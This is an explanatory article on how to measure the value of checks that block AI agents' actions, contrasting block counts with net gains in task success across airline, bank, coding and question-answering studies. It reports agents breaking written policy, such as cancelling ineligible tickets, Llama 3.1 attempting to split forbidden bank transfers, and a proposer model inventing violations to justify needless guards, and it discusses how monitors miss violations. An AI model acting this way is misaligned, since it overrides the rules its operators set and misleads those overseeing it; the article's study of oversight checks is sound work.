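# Measuring the value of a check that blocks errors: errors stopped and downstream success gained

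## What is an error-blocking check, and which two numbers describe its value?

An error-blocking check is a step in a software system that inspects an input or a proposed action and either allows or rejects it. The validation rules on a bank's payment form are an everyday example. Developers now put such checks around AI agents, which can move money, edit files or change bookings without a person approving each step. Two numbers describe a check's value. The first is the number of errors it stops, and the second is the change it makes in how often the whole task ends correctly. A check can stop many errors while task success stays flat or even falls, though people easily take the first number as a stand-in for the second.

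### Agents and their tools

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) defines an agent as a language model in a control loop that receives a goal, calls tools, and continues until it decides that it has finished. A tool is a program function, such as "look up this reservation". The model writes out the function's name and arguments, the surrounding software runs it, and the result is added to the text the model reads at its next step. Some tools only read, while others write, meaning that they change something outside the conversation. A task can take a dozen steps or more, and whatever enters the text early stays there and influences later steps.

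Much of the research on checks for agents uses a simulated airline service desk. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a written policy to follow, six tools that write to a database and seven that do not. The database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer. The agent can see the database only through its tools, and each of the 50 tasks has exactly one correct outcome under the policy.

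### A cancellation that the policy forbids

The preprint of the same work, *τ-bench* (2024), gives the airline's cancellation rule in full. A customer may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business tickets can still be cancelled, but economy and basic economy tickets need travel insurance that covers the reason. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) quotes a newer wording that lists these as four grounds, any one of which is enough. The booking software enforces none of them. The policy document warns the agent that "The API does not check these", where "API" means the set of tools.

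Suppose a customer wants to cancel an economy ticket that she bought three days ago without insurance. She tells the agent that she booked it this morning. The agent has the cancellation policy in its instructions, but it takes her word for the date and calls the cancellation tool. The tool confirms that the reservation exists and sets its status to cancelled. No error appears, and the agent reports success. This cancellation is a corruption, a term that covers both forbidden changes to a system's state and false inputs that the system accepts into its records or reasoning, such as the wrong booking date.

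Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this kind of failure on the airline tasks of a successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025). With gpt-4o-mini, an inexpensive model, 78% of the failures they observed left the database wrong without any tool raising an error. They added a check between the model's proposed call and the tool. It looks up the reservation, tests fare class, timing, insurance and flown segments against the policy, and rejects the call if the reservation is not eligible. In such a rejection, or block, the tool never runs, the booking stands, and the model receives the reason instead of the tool's usual result. In one benchmark task, a customer gives false context to try to get a forbidden cancellation, much as in the case above. Agents with the checks solved it in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16.

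For the economy ticket, this is a true block because the cancellation was wrong. If the ticket had been business class and the check had misread the cabin, the same rejection would have been a false block. Telling the two apart can require reading the policy. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a refused flight change that also appears in the benchmark's reference solution. The reference upgrades the ticket out of basic economy before changing the flights, but the agent requested the change while the ticket was still basic economy, which the policy forbids. The refusal was therefore a true block, although an auditor who only matched tool calls against the reference would record it as a false one.

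A true block prevents a corruption only if no other part of the system would have stopped the same error. The airline's tool accepts any well-formed cancellation, so nothing after the check would stop a wrong one. In the benchmark's retail shop, the cancellation tool refuses to cancel an order that is no longer pending. A check in front of that tool can correctly reject the same call without preventing any corruption.

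Downstream success is whether the whole task ends with the correct result. Yao and colleagues compare the database at the end of the conversation with the one correct database, and look for the required information in the agent's replies. For the customer above, the reservation must still stand and nothing else may have changed. The block protects only the reservation. If the agent then grants her a compensation certificate she isn't entitled to, the task fails even though the check worked. Yao and colleagues concede that their scoring can miss rule violations, because an agent can reach the right database by a forbidden route, for instance by processing a return that the customer never confirmed.

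### Where a check can sit

The cancellation check runs just before an action. A check can also run earlier, before the system stores a fact, or later, before it releases an answer.

Afoud and Wu propose a design for the earlier position, though their pilot study did not build it. The agent's record of completed work accepts an entry only after it passes a check, so later steps never use rejected attempts. One of their pilot runs shows why this is needed. The agent was asked for the son of an explorer and split the question into four steps. The second step retrieved the wrong man. The third used that answer and returned James Cook, and the fourth found nothing. Each intermediate answer passed the checks then in place because it was non-empty, of the right type for its own step, and present in a source paragraph. No check tested whether the steps fitted together, so the agent did not detect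 that the third step needed a region and had received a person.

At the other end, the same pilot tests the final answer, including whether there is one and whether it is the kind of thing the question asks for. Such tests come too late to prevent a cancelled booking, but they do cover harm in the reply itself, which a check on actions misses. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a check inspecting every tool call, attacks whose damage lies in the text of a reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes, against 41.0% without the check.

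### Fixed rules, judges and repairs

Checks also differ in how they decide what to block. The airline check is a short program that applies a fixed rule. It takes the proposed call and the current state of the database and returns "allow" or "reject". It calls no model, and the same input always gives the same result. Sankar and colleagues go further by writing their rules in Lean 4, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, which lets them prove that the running check agrees with a separate formal definition of its rules.

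A rule can still be wrong. Reddy and colleagues audited their own rules against the benchmark's reference solutions and found that the cancellation rule was right in all 161 of its blocks, but a rule about baggage allowance was right in only 2 of 42. Designers must also choose what happens when a rule cannot produce a result. In the airline study, the call goes ahead if the check crashes, whereas Sankar and colleagues' check rejects any call for which the evidence is missing or malformed. Rejecting calls in these cases stops more errors but risks more false blocks, so the choice can change both of the numbers that describe a check's value.

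Developers use a second model call as a judge for questions that a short program can't answer, such as whether an email contains personal information or whether the evidence supports an answer. In *OSGuard* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer's screen, the judge receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Judges slow agents down. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, rebuilt a published system in which a model reads the whole dialogue before every state-changing call, and found that it needed 347 extra model calls over 250 airline conversations and lengthened the average run by 74%. Judges can also miss violations or block acceptable actions. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, derives the lowest rate of false blocks that any rule can reach at a given rate of missed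 violations, when the judge's information is fixed. For a judge at that limit, reducing misses never lowers the rate of false blocks and usually raises it.

A rule or a judge may simply reject an item, while a repair replaces it with a correct one. Sankar and colleagues give the example of an account that has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget when the agent proposes to spend another 70. If the task allows a smaller amount, a repair changes the 70 to 40, whereas a bare rejection only reports that the call did not run. Many checks fall between the two and send the agent a hint. The checks in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can pass a call, block it or return corrective feedback, such as a note that a required user ID is missing, which the agent must then use to fix the call itself.

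The call for the economy ticket can't be repaired, since no version of the cancellation is permissible. The agent should leave the booking alone and explain why. When a repair does exist and the check supplies it, the check does part of the agent's work, so any rise in success mixes the effect of the rejection with the effect of the supplied value. Even a hint makes the effect of the rejection harder to isolate. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement they measured may come from the reason given in the rejection message rather than from the block alone.

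### Errors stopped and success gained

Errors stopped is the easier number to obtain, at least as a raw count of blocks, which anyone with the system's log can make. Counting true blocks requires someone to judge each block, and counting prevented corruptions also requires knowing what else would have caught the error. These counts can differ widely. Sankar and colleagues ran five models through 278 customer-service tasks each. A check that gave a bare refusal blocked 983 calls. Without any check, the same models on the same tasks executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the data. Part of the difference comes from repetition. Agents often retried a call that the check had just refused, and the 983 blocked calls came from 620 distinct actions.

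The other number is the net effect, which is the success rate with the check minus the success rate without it on the same tasks. A log from the guarded system is not enough to calculate this, because it shows that the check stopped a cancellation and how the task ended, but not how the task would have ended if the cancellation had gone through. The task might have failed, as it would have for the economy ticket, or it might have succeeded if the block was false. It might also fail with or without the check because the agent mishandled another part of the customer's request.

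Blocking also changes what the agent does next. On one airline task in the study by Reddy and colleagues, the agent kept triggering the same rejection instead of finding a permissible plan, and it failed all five times. More generally, Ray proves that two systems can behave identically without a check and have equally accurate judges, yet behave differently after the first block, when one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Records of unguarded runs are therefore not enough to determine how a guarded system will behave. Ray also ran 389 tasks containing instructions planted by an attacker, with and without one judge. The attack succeeded only without the judge in 34 tasks and only with it in 5.

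The remedy is to run the same tasks with the check switched off and compare the results. *AgentGuard* (2026), a study of checks on coding agents, does this for single actions. Its reviewers credited the check with a safety gain only if the bad action occurred in the run without it. They also found that some legitimate work went undone in 55 of 300 executions. The comparison has to cover many tasks because the agent and the simulated customer both vary from run to run.

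The two numbers can be far apart. In a hypothetical case, an operator runs 1,000 tasks with a check in place and counts 200 blocks. On the same tasks without the check, the agent completes 16 fewer. The count of 200 refusals is useful to anyone who must account for attempted rule-breaking or look into the refusals. If the purpose of the check is to get more work finished, the figure to use is the 16 additional tasks that ended correctly because of it.

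Measured cases also show only a loose link between the number of blocks and the gain in successes. In the study by Reddy and colleagues, 132 blocks over 250 runs accompanied 31 more successes. Yu and colleagues tested automatically generated rules on both the airline and the retail shop. On the airline, the rules made 226 blocks and success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. That gain is statistically clear only under a stricter score, which requires an agent to succeed on the same task in all of two, three or four attempts. In the shop, the rules made nearly as many blocks, 208, but success went from 52.4% to 50.2%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

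## What does a count of blocked errors show?

To get the number of prevented corruptions from a raw block count, an analyst has to subtract repeated blocks of the same retried action, false blocks, and blocks of errors that would have been harmless without the check. Suppose that 80 of the hypothetical operator's 200 blocks were repeats of a call the agent had already tried. Of the remaining 120, 30 stopped correct calls, and another 50 stopped calls that the booking tool would have refused anyway. The check then prevented 40 corruptions, a fifth of the logged blocks.

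### Repeats, overlaps and the unit of counting

An evaluator can remove repeats using only the log, and doing so can change the count considerably. Sankar and colleagues ran two versions of their check with the same rules. One only refused the call, and the other also told the agent why. With only a refusal, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. When it was also given the reason, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 distinct actions. A comparison of raw counts would credit the less informative version with stopping almost twice as many errors.

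You can't tell from the log alone which blocks prevented nothing. The retail shop that Yu and colleagues used for their tests allows only one modification per order, so an agent that changes the items can't then change the delivery address, with or without a check. When the check rejects the address change, the log records another block, but the order ends up the same as it would have without the check.

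The count also depends on the unit. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), another study of rule checks on the airline and retail tasks, reports both blocked calls and runs with at least one block. On the airline tasks, the check blocked 93 calls in 68 of 600 runs, and 52 of those 68 runs still succeeded. The same results can therefore be reported as 93 blocked calls, blocks in 11% of runs, or blocks in 16 failed runs.

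The choice between counting blocks and counting affected runs matters more when agents keep trying after a block. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents on computers locked down under a strict security policy, and 675 of 2,051 runs hit at least one block. Network access was blocked in 500 runs and the use of administrator rights in 283. But runs with a network block had 10.5 of them on average, against 1.4 for administrator rights, so there were about 13 times as many network blocks in total. Five of the 88 tasks with complete records produced half of all the blocks, so a total over all tasks depends heavily on those five.

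On tasks that the policy affected, failing runs had 2.7 times as many blocked actions as passing runs. The study treats this as an association, not as evidence that the blocks caused the failures. An agent that is already stuck may well keep trying forbidden actions, which would raise the count.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Two ratios describe how well a check separates errors from correct items. Precision is the share of blocked items that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors that the check blocks. An analyst can estimate precision by examining only the blocked items, but estimating recall also requires looking for errors among the items that passed.

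Both ratios depend on whether blocks or runs are counted. Suppose a check makes one true block in each of eight runs. In each of two other runs, it blocks a correct call, and the agent retries until it has received ten false blocks. Precision is 8 out of 28, or 29%, per block, but 8 out of 10, or 80%, per run with at least one block.

Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of incoming items that are wrong. If *e* is the base rate, *c* the recall and *f* the share of correct items that the check wrongly blocks, then

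precision = *e·c* / (*e·c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*).

When errors are rare, correct items so outnumber them that even a tiny *f* produces more false blocks than true ones. A check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives realistic values for *c* and *f*. In its "auto mode", classifiers built on a language model approve or reject actions in place of the user. They are meant to stop actions such as deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction, which Anthropic lists among its own incidents. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, Anthropic's tests found that the check mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of overeager ones, a recall of 83%. The table below shows what the same check would do with 100,000 actions at each of several invented base rates.

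| Wrong actions among 100,000 | True blocks | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 360 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% |

True and false blocks are equally common when about one action in 210 is wrong. Total blocks fall from 8,660 in the first row to 483 in the last, although the check recognises errors equally well in every row. A fall in the block count or in precision may therefore mean only that the agent has improved.

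### A low precision on business email

Kwon (2026) encountered this problem in *FACTWASH* with a check on an assistant's memory. Many assistants condense conversations into stored notes, which can remove signs of doubt. In Kwon's example, the remark "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" becomes a dated statement that Alice has administrator status, and a later step gives her access because of it. The check uses word lists to compare each note with its source. It flags notes that have lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation, a condition or a date, and some notes that have lost the figures behind a conclusion.

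Kwon had a model extract 1,415 notes from the Enron emails, a public archive of business correspondence, and the check flagged 406 of them. Kwon then labelled a sample of the notes by whether each would mislead a later reader, without seeing which ones the check had flagged. The check's precision was 0.34 on the 47 flagged notes in the sample. It was 0.73 on another set of notes, but that was an easier test because Kwon had used those notes to choose the check's thresholds.

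Kwon first took the 0.34 as a measure of the detector but later withdrew that reading. According to the paper, the figure mostly reflects the low base rate of the errors the check targets. Of the 29 bad notes in the sample, only 2 had lost a qualification. The other 27 contained invented, inferred or wrong claims, which the check does not look for. People seldom hedge about contested facts in business email, so a dropped hedge there usually does no harm. In a set of conversations built to contain hearsay, 11 of 20 bad notes had the kind of error the check targets.

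The check flagged 47 notes with a precision of 0.34, which means 16 of the flags were correct. The whole sample held only 2 errors of the targeted kind, so at least 14 of those 16 notes were bad for some other reason. The check passed another 47 notes, and 13 of them were bad. A flagged note was therefore bad 34% of the time and an unflagged one 28% of the time, so the flags carried very little information on this material. These figures are rough because Kwon was the only labeller and gave the same label on a second pass to just 28 of 40 notes. Kwon sensibly reports no recall for the targeted errors, since the sample held only 2.

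A low flag count doesn't prove that the notes are free of errors. Kwon's check marks a note as uncheckable if it cannot match the note to any sentence in the source. A memory system that rewrites heavily or stores very little therefore gives the check fewer chances to flag anything. For this reason, Kwon reports the flag rate alongside the share of notes that the check could not match and the share of sources that produced no note.

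### Guards against failures that never happen

When the base rate of errors is zero, a check has nothing to stop and its recall is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. The check can still look successful. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied automated systems in which a language model, the proposer, reads records of an agent's past runs and adds guards to prevent the failures it finds. They built a small board game and offered the proposer several guards, including one that blocked an illegal special move the game's software could not generate.

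When the researchers planted a real violation in the records, the proposer switched this guard on in all 60 runs. When every move was legal and nothing stood out, it left the guard off in all 60. When every move was legal but some games repeated a square, it switched the guard on in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that had not occurred. Repetition breaks a rule in many board games, but not in this one. Three equally visible patterns that resemble no familiar rule produced no such errors in 180 runs.

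The result applies less broadly than the headline rate suggests. One of the five proposer models, glm-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases. The effect also disappeared when the researchers stated that the list of rules was complete, or when they stopped telling the proposer that it was looking at failed games.

The unnecessary guard changed no game, so the usual score could not reveal it. That score was the share of games with no failure left after the guards had run, and it was already 100% before anyone added a guard. In another experiment, the proposer suggested guards over repeated rounds, and the system kept any that did not lower the score. After four rounds, 11 of 60 sequences contained the unnecessary guard. When the system instead required each new guard to stop a confirmed failure, none of the 60 sequences contained it, and the system still accepted the guards against real failures.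 Counting the unnecessary guard's own blocks would have helped identify it, because the count would have been zero.

### Would the error have gone through?

A check may correctly block an error that would never have taken effect. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tried to measure attempts and effects separately. Their agents handled transfers in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into smaller ones. The attempt rate came from runs in which the software blocked forbidden transfers, and the effect rate came from runs in which it recorded them but let them go through. For Llama 3.1, on requests that called for some arithmetic first, the attempt rate was 82% and the effect rate was 41%.

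Enforcement was switched off in the runs that produced the 41%, which doesn't fit the paper's interpretation of the difference as violations that enforcement suppressed. If the two sets of runs are comparable, blocking could have prevented at most 41%, and a count of runs with a block would overstate the benefit by a factor of two.

There is some reason to doubt that the 82% and the 41% are comparable. According to the paper, the agent had identical information in both settings, and the model was set to give its most likely output every time. In the paper's illustrative case, however, the agent opens with a single transfer of $2,000 when blocking is on and with the first of two $1,000 transfers when blocking is off, so the two runs diverged before any block could have influenced the agent. The paper also gives the sample as 100 scenarios in one place and 50 in another. The two figures are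 best taken as a sign that attempts and effects can differ widely, not as a precise ratio.

The attempts are evidence of whether the model itself follows the rules. With tools available, Llama 3.1 broke the transfer rules or tried to in 63% of plain requests, 85% of requests that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment, and 12% of those that stressed an emergency. It never recommended a violation when it could only reply in text. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, made no such attempts on plain requests but made them in 76% of the ambiguous ones. An operator who looks only at the ledger of a guarded bank will find no forbidden transfers and may conclude that the model follows the rules. The blocked attempts are evidence that it doesn't, which matters if the check fails or someone moves the model to a system without one.

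Credit is harder to assign when a guard screens requests before they reach the model, because the model may refuse bad requests on its own. Users often can't tell whether a refusal came from the guard or the model, but the operator can, because a guard's block replaces the model's reply and usually has fixed wording. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the guard's refusals from the model's and found that one guard's share ranged from 0% to 99% across test conditions that would have the same description in a results table.

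A guard's share of the refusals can overstate what the guard adds, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests itself. Suppose 100 forbidden requests arrive, the guard blocks 60, and the model refuses 30 of the other 40. The guard produced two thirds of the 90 refusals. But if the model alone would have refused 75 of the 100, the guard stopped only 15 requests that would otherwise have succeeded. The operator can't learn the 75 from the guarded system, because the model never saw the 60 requests the guard blocked.

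### Errors, potential harm and harm in a hospital

Errors also differ in how much they matter. Research on hospital bar-code checks has dealt with this for longer than research on AI agents has. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's packaging, and the system warns the nurse if they don't match the order. Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, observed 14,041 medication administrations in an academic hospital, on units with and without the system.

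The researchers counted doses given too early or too late as timing errors, separately from other administration errors. Two clinicians then reviewed the errors and classified those that could have injured a patient as potential adverse drug events. Non-timing errors fell from 11.5% to 6.8% of administrations, and the potential adverse drug events from them fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Per 1,000 administrations, that is 47 fewer errors but only 15 fewer that the clinicians thought could cause harm. Timing errors fell by 27.3%, but the potential adverse drug events from them did not change significantly. None of these figures measures how many patients were actually injured.

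The trial compares error rates on the two groups of units instead of counting the scanner's warnings, so repeated warnings, false warnings and mistakes that the nurse would have noticed anyway do not inflate the result as they would a count of blocks. However, the researchers compared units before and after the hospital introduced the system and did not assign them at random, so other changes in the same period may explain part of the drop. The size of the benefit elsewhere is also uncertain. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, the protocol for a newer study, cites four systematic reviews. They suggest that bar-code checks reduce errors such as the wrong drug, dose or patient and have little effect on timing, but the results of the individual studies vary considerably.

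### Uses of a block count

Despite these problems, block counts are easy to collect and useful, most obviously for finding faults upstream of the check. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* sorts its blocks by the rule behind them. In the airline setting, 42 blocks concerned cancellations of ineligible reservations and 22 concerned bags the customer had not requested. In the shop setting, the largest groups were 29 about product availability, 27 about missing customer confirmation and 18 about authentication. A developer can use these counts to rewrite the instructions on baggage, or make the agent look up availability before it proposes an exchange, and then watch whether that group of blocks shrinks. False blocks are less of a problem for this purpose, since a group full of them points to a fault in the rule.

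Repeated blocks distort a count of errors, but they are a useful sign that an agent is stuck. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Blocks can also show that a rule is wrong, as they did for the airline baggage rule that was right in only 2 of 42 cases. A developer can look for such faults before deployment by running the rules over actions known to be correct. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* did this with the airline benchmark's reference solutions. It dropped a rule against cancelling trips with flown segments, which the solutions contradicted, and corrected a rule that treated a switch between two New York airports, JFK and LaGuardia, as a change of destination. Afterwards the rules blocked none of the 49 database changes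 in the reference solutions. This result is weaker evidence of precision than it looks, because the same solutions had guided the corrections.

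## What is the causal effect of a check on downstream success?

The causal effect of a check on a task is the difference between the result with the check and the result without it. Each result is either a success or a failure, so every task falls into one of four groups.

| | Fails with the check | Succeeds with the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without the check** | Fails either way | Recovery |
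| **Succeeds without the check** | Disruption | Succeeds either way |

Filling in the table requires running the same tasks with and without the check. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Intervention Paradox* with 100 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. Without a check, an agent built on the model Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly. With a check, it got 11 of those 58 wrong and 7 of the other 42 right. That leaves 47 questions it answered correctly both times and 35 it answered wrongly both times. Success fell from 58% to 54%.

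Only recoveries and disruptions change the success rate, but blocks can occur in all four groups. Many errors do no lasting damage, because agents often notice and correct them. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered without help from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, and from 66 of 201 (32.8%) on web tasks. They typically recovered in two or three steps. A check may therefore correctly block an error in a task that would have succeeded anyway.

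### From four groups to one formula

Suppose that *F* of *N* tasks fail without the check and the other *S* succeed. With the check, *C* of the failures become successes and *B* of the successes become failures. The net effect is then (*C* − *B*)/*N*. Vasudev and colleagues rewrite this with three rates:

- the baseline failure rate, *p* = *F*/*N*
- the recovery rate, *r* = *C*/*F*
- the disruption rate, *d* = *B*/*S*

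Recoveries make up a share *p·r* of all tasks and disruptions a share (1 − *p*)·*d*, so

net effect = *p·r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*.

The check raises success if *p·r* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*d*. Adding *p·d* to both sides and dividing by *r* + *d* turns this condition into

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

For the 100 questions, *p* is 42%, *r* is 7/42 or 16.7%, and *d* is 11/58 or 19.0%. A check with these rates would have helped only if the agent had failed more than 53% of the questions.

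The same check can therefore help a weak agent and harm a strong one. For a check with a recovery rate of 50% and a disruption rate of 5%, the threshold is 9%. If the agent fails 30% of its tasks, the check gains 15 points through recoveries and loses 3.5 through disruptions. If the agent fails only 5%, the check gains 2.5 points and loses 4.75. In practice, *r* and *d* also vary between agents, so it isn't safe to reuse an old model's values for a new one.

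A false block may not cause a disruption, because the agent may find another way to finish the task, and a true block can cause one, because some tasks succeed despite a violation. In the retail shop, Yu and colleagues found that 52 of the 239 runs that succeeded without a check contained a change that the written policy forbids. The number drops to about 24 if the policy is read to let one confirmation from the customer cover several changes. On either reading, a check that correctly enforces the policy could make some of these runs fail.

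### An accurate critic that lowers success

Vasudev and colleagues tested a check called a critic, a small language model that reads the agent's run so far and estimates the probability that the task will fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs on HotPotQA and on GAIA, a collection of tasks for general assistants, and labeled each step with the final result of its task. On tasks excluded from training, the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a higher failure score to a random step from a failed run than to a random step from a successful run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

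When the critic's predicted risk of failure exceeded 60%, the system intervened in one of two ways. A rollback restored the state before the agent's last action and let the agent try again. A warning alerted the agent to the predicted failure but left the action in place, so it was not strictly a block. The researchers tested each method with the critic's original probabilities and with probabilities rescaled to correct for overconfidence, for a total of four variants. The system could intervene up to three times per task.

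They tested three agent models on HotPotQA, on 30 GAIA tasks and on 202 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The table gives the success rate without the critic, then the rate with the best of the four variants.

| Benchmark | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
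| ALFWorld | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

For MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA, even the best variant was 25.5 points below the baseline. The only clear gain was 2.8 points (p = 0.014), for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld with warnings and the original probabilities. Unless that p-value already accounts for the four variants tried, a simple correction would raise it to about 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as evidence of the effect's direction, not as a precise estimate of its size.

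All the observed disruptions were in tasks that the agent would otherwise have solved within its first step or two. In one, the agent immediately gave the correct year, 1974, but changed its answer to 2004 after three interventions. In another, the agent first answered correctly, but the interventions set off a series of searches and it ran out of steps without giving a final answer. This failure was common with MiniMax-M2.1, whose share of unanswered HotPotQA questions rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Interventions sometimes helped, also by prompting more research. When asked which of two singers had released more solo albums, the agent first guessed wrong, then found the right answer after three interventions.

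The published success rates are enough to calculate *r* and *d* for each model. Vasudev and colleagues calculated how often each agent would succeed if the critic intervened only in tasks that fail without it. This would cause no disruptions, so the gain over the baseline would be *p·r*. The actual success rate is lower than this ideal by (1 − *p*)·*d*. These two differences give the following rates for rollback with rescaled probabilities on HotPotQA.

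| Agent model | *p* | *r* | *d* | Threshold for *p* | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43.0% | 17.9% | 17.5% | 49% | −2.3 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 29.7% | 15.8% | 9.0% | 36% | −1.6 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36.0% | 11.1% | 46.1% | 81% | −25.5 points |

The recovery rates are fairly similar, while the highest disruption rate is five times the lowest. Most of the difference between the models thus comes from what interruptions do to runs that were going well. (An appendix to the paper pools counts from HotPotQA and GAIA and arrives at other rates. Those would imply clear gains for Qwen-3-8B and GLM-4.7, which contradicts the measured success rates, so they are a poor basis for any conclusion.)

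The recovery rates also limit how much a better critic could improve this kind of intervention. Even with perfect foresight and no disruptions, rollback would have added only 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA.

### What the critic's accuracy leaves out

The critic's AUROC of 0.94 measures how well it ranks steps, not how many it flags. A critic can rank failures above successes and still score most successes above the 60% threshold. In the run of 100 questions described above, 78 received at least three interventions, although only 42 would have failed without any. Therefore, at least 36 questions that the agent would have answered correctly received three or more interventions. Success stayed below the baseline at all six thresholds tested, from 40% to 90%.

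A predictor can also get a high AUROC by telling hard tasks from easy ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the run and gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, but 0.50 within either task, because it gives all ten attempts the same score. When the researchers compared runs of the same task by the same model, monitors that judged a run early on had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55.

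Vasudev and colleagues pooled steps from 21 test tasks and three agents, so their 0.94 may partly reflect task difficulty. One of their own comparisons is consistent with this. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, success was 57% with no interventions, 51% with the critic's interventions, and 49% with interventions at random moments at the same rate as the critic's. The researchers conclude that intervening causes most of the harm, whatever triggers it, but the result also fits a critic that is poor at picking the right moment.

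The effect of timing differed between benchmarks. When the system waited until after the fifth step to intervene, success on HotPotQA was 53%, slightly better than when the critic could act from the start. On ALFWorld, the same delay removed the gain. Success was 4.3% with late rollbacks and 5.8% with late warnings, the latter being the same as without a critic. Delay protects early successes but loses early chances to rescue a failing run.

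### A trial on 50 tasks

Because the formula needs only three rates, Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating them in a small trial before deployment. Their trial used 50 ALFWorld tasks and Qwen-3-8B, which failed about 89% of the time without the critic. They estimated *r* at about 12% and *d* at about 56%, which puts the threshold at 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The failure rate exceeded this threshold, so they predicted a gain.

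The formula also gives the size of the gain, which is 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047, or 4.7 points, using the unrounded failure rate of 89.3%. This is exactly the gain the trial measured for rollback. The match confirms the arithmetic but is not independent evidence, because the rates and the gain come from the same runs. On all 202 tasks, rollback added 1.1 or 2.1 points, depending on whether the critic's probabilities were rescaled, so the trial correctly indicated a gain but overestimated its size by a factor of at least two.

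Much of the error probably comes from small counts. The figures are consistent with 150 runs, three for each task, with 16 successes at baseline. If so, the critic disrupted 9 of the 16 successes and recovered 16 of the 134 failures. Trials on tasks that an agent nearly always fails will have the same problem, because they provide few successes for estimating *d*.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the ALFWorld gains by saying that *d/r* is below 1 wherever intervention helped there. That is true for the number of tasks, since recoveries outnumbered disruptions, but not for the rates as the paper defines them. The critic disrupted 56% of the successes and recovered 12% of the failures, so *d/r* was 4.7. Success rose only because there were so few successes to disrupt. The paper also advises developers to avoid intervention when *d/r* exceeds 1, but applying that advice to the rates would have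 ruled out the one benchmark where intervention worked. A ratio above 1 means only that the agent must fail more than half its tasks before the check can help.

### Fixed rules that raise success

Reddy and colleagues' airline rules respond only to particular forbidden changes, not to a general risk of failure. With four such rules, gpt-4o-mini's success rose from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). The share of tasks solved in all five attempts rose by 18 points, from 8.0% to 26.0%.

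The researchers then repeated the experiment with 15 new runs of each task. Success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, a gain of 12.3 points. Luck in the original runs is therefore an unlikely explanation, but because the second experiment used the same 50 tasks and the same rules, it can't show whether the rules would help as much on new requests. Results from other groups make the gain more credible, although they come from the same benchmark. Yu and colleagues raised the success of another model, Llama-3.3-70B, from 22.8% to 46.8% with their automatically generated rules.

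The formula helps explain why these rules did so much better than the critic. In the airline benchmark, a forbidden change usually leaves the database wrong, so the task has failed as soon as the tool accepts it. A true block therefore tends to fall in a run that would otherwise fail, where it can't cause a disruption. Recovery is also easier than on HotPotQA, where an agent whose wrong step has been undone still has to find the answer. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, the correct result in 24 of the 50 airline tasks is an unchanged database. In such a task, blocking the forbidden change may be most of what the agent needs.

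The same work tested its own rules on 100 pairs of airline runs with the model Qwen3-235B, and success rose from 39% to 54%. With 10 disruptions, a net gain of 15 runs implies 25 recoveries. So *r* is 25/61, or 41%, and *d* is 10/39, or 26%. The failure rate without the check was 61%, above the threshold of 38%. Both rates include chance differences between reruns, since the check blocked nothing in 6 of the 10 disrupted runs. It blocked something in only 24 runs, and 4 of those were disrupted, so at least 5 of the 25 recoveries happened without a block.

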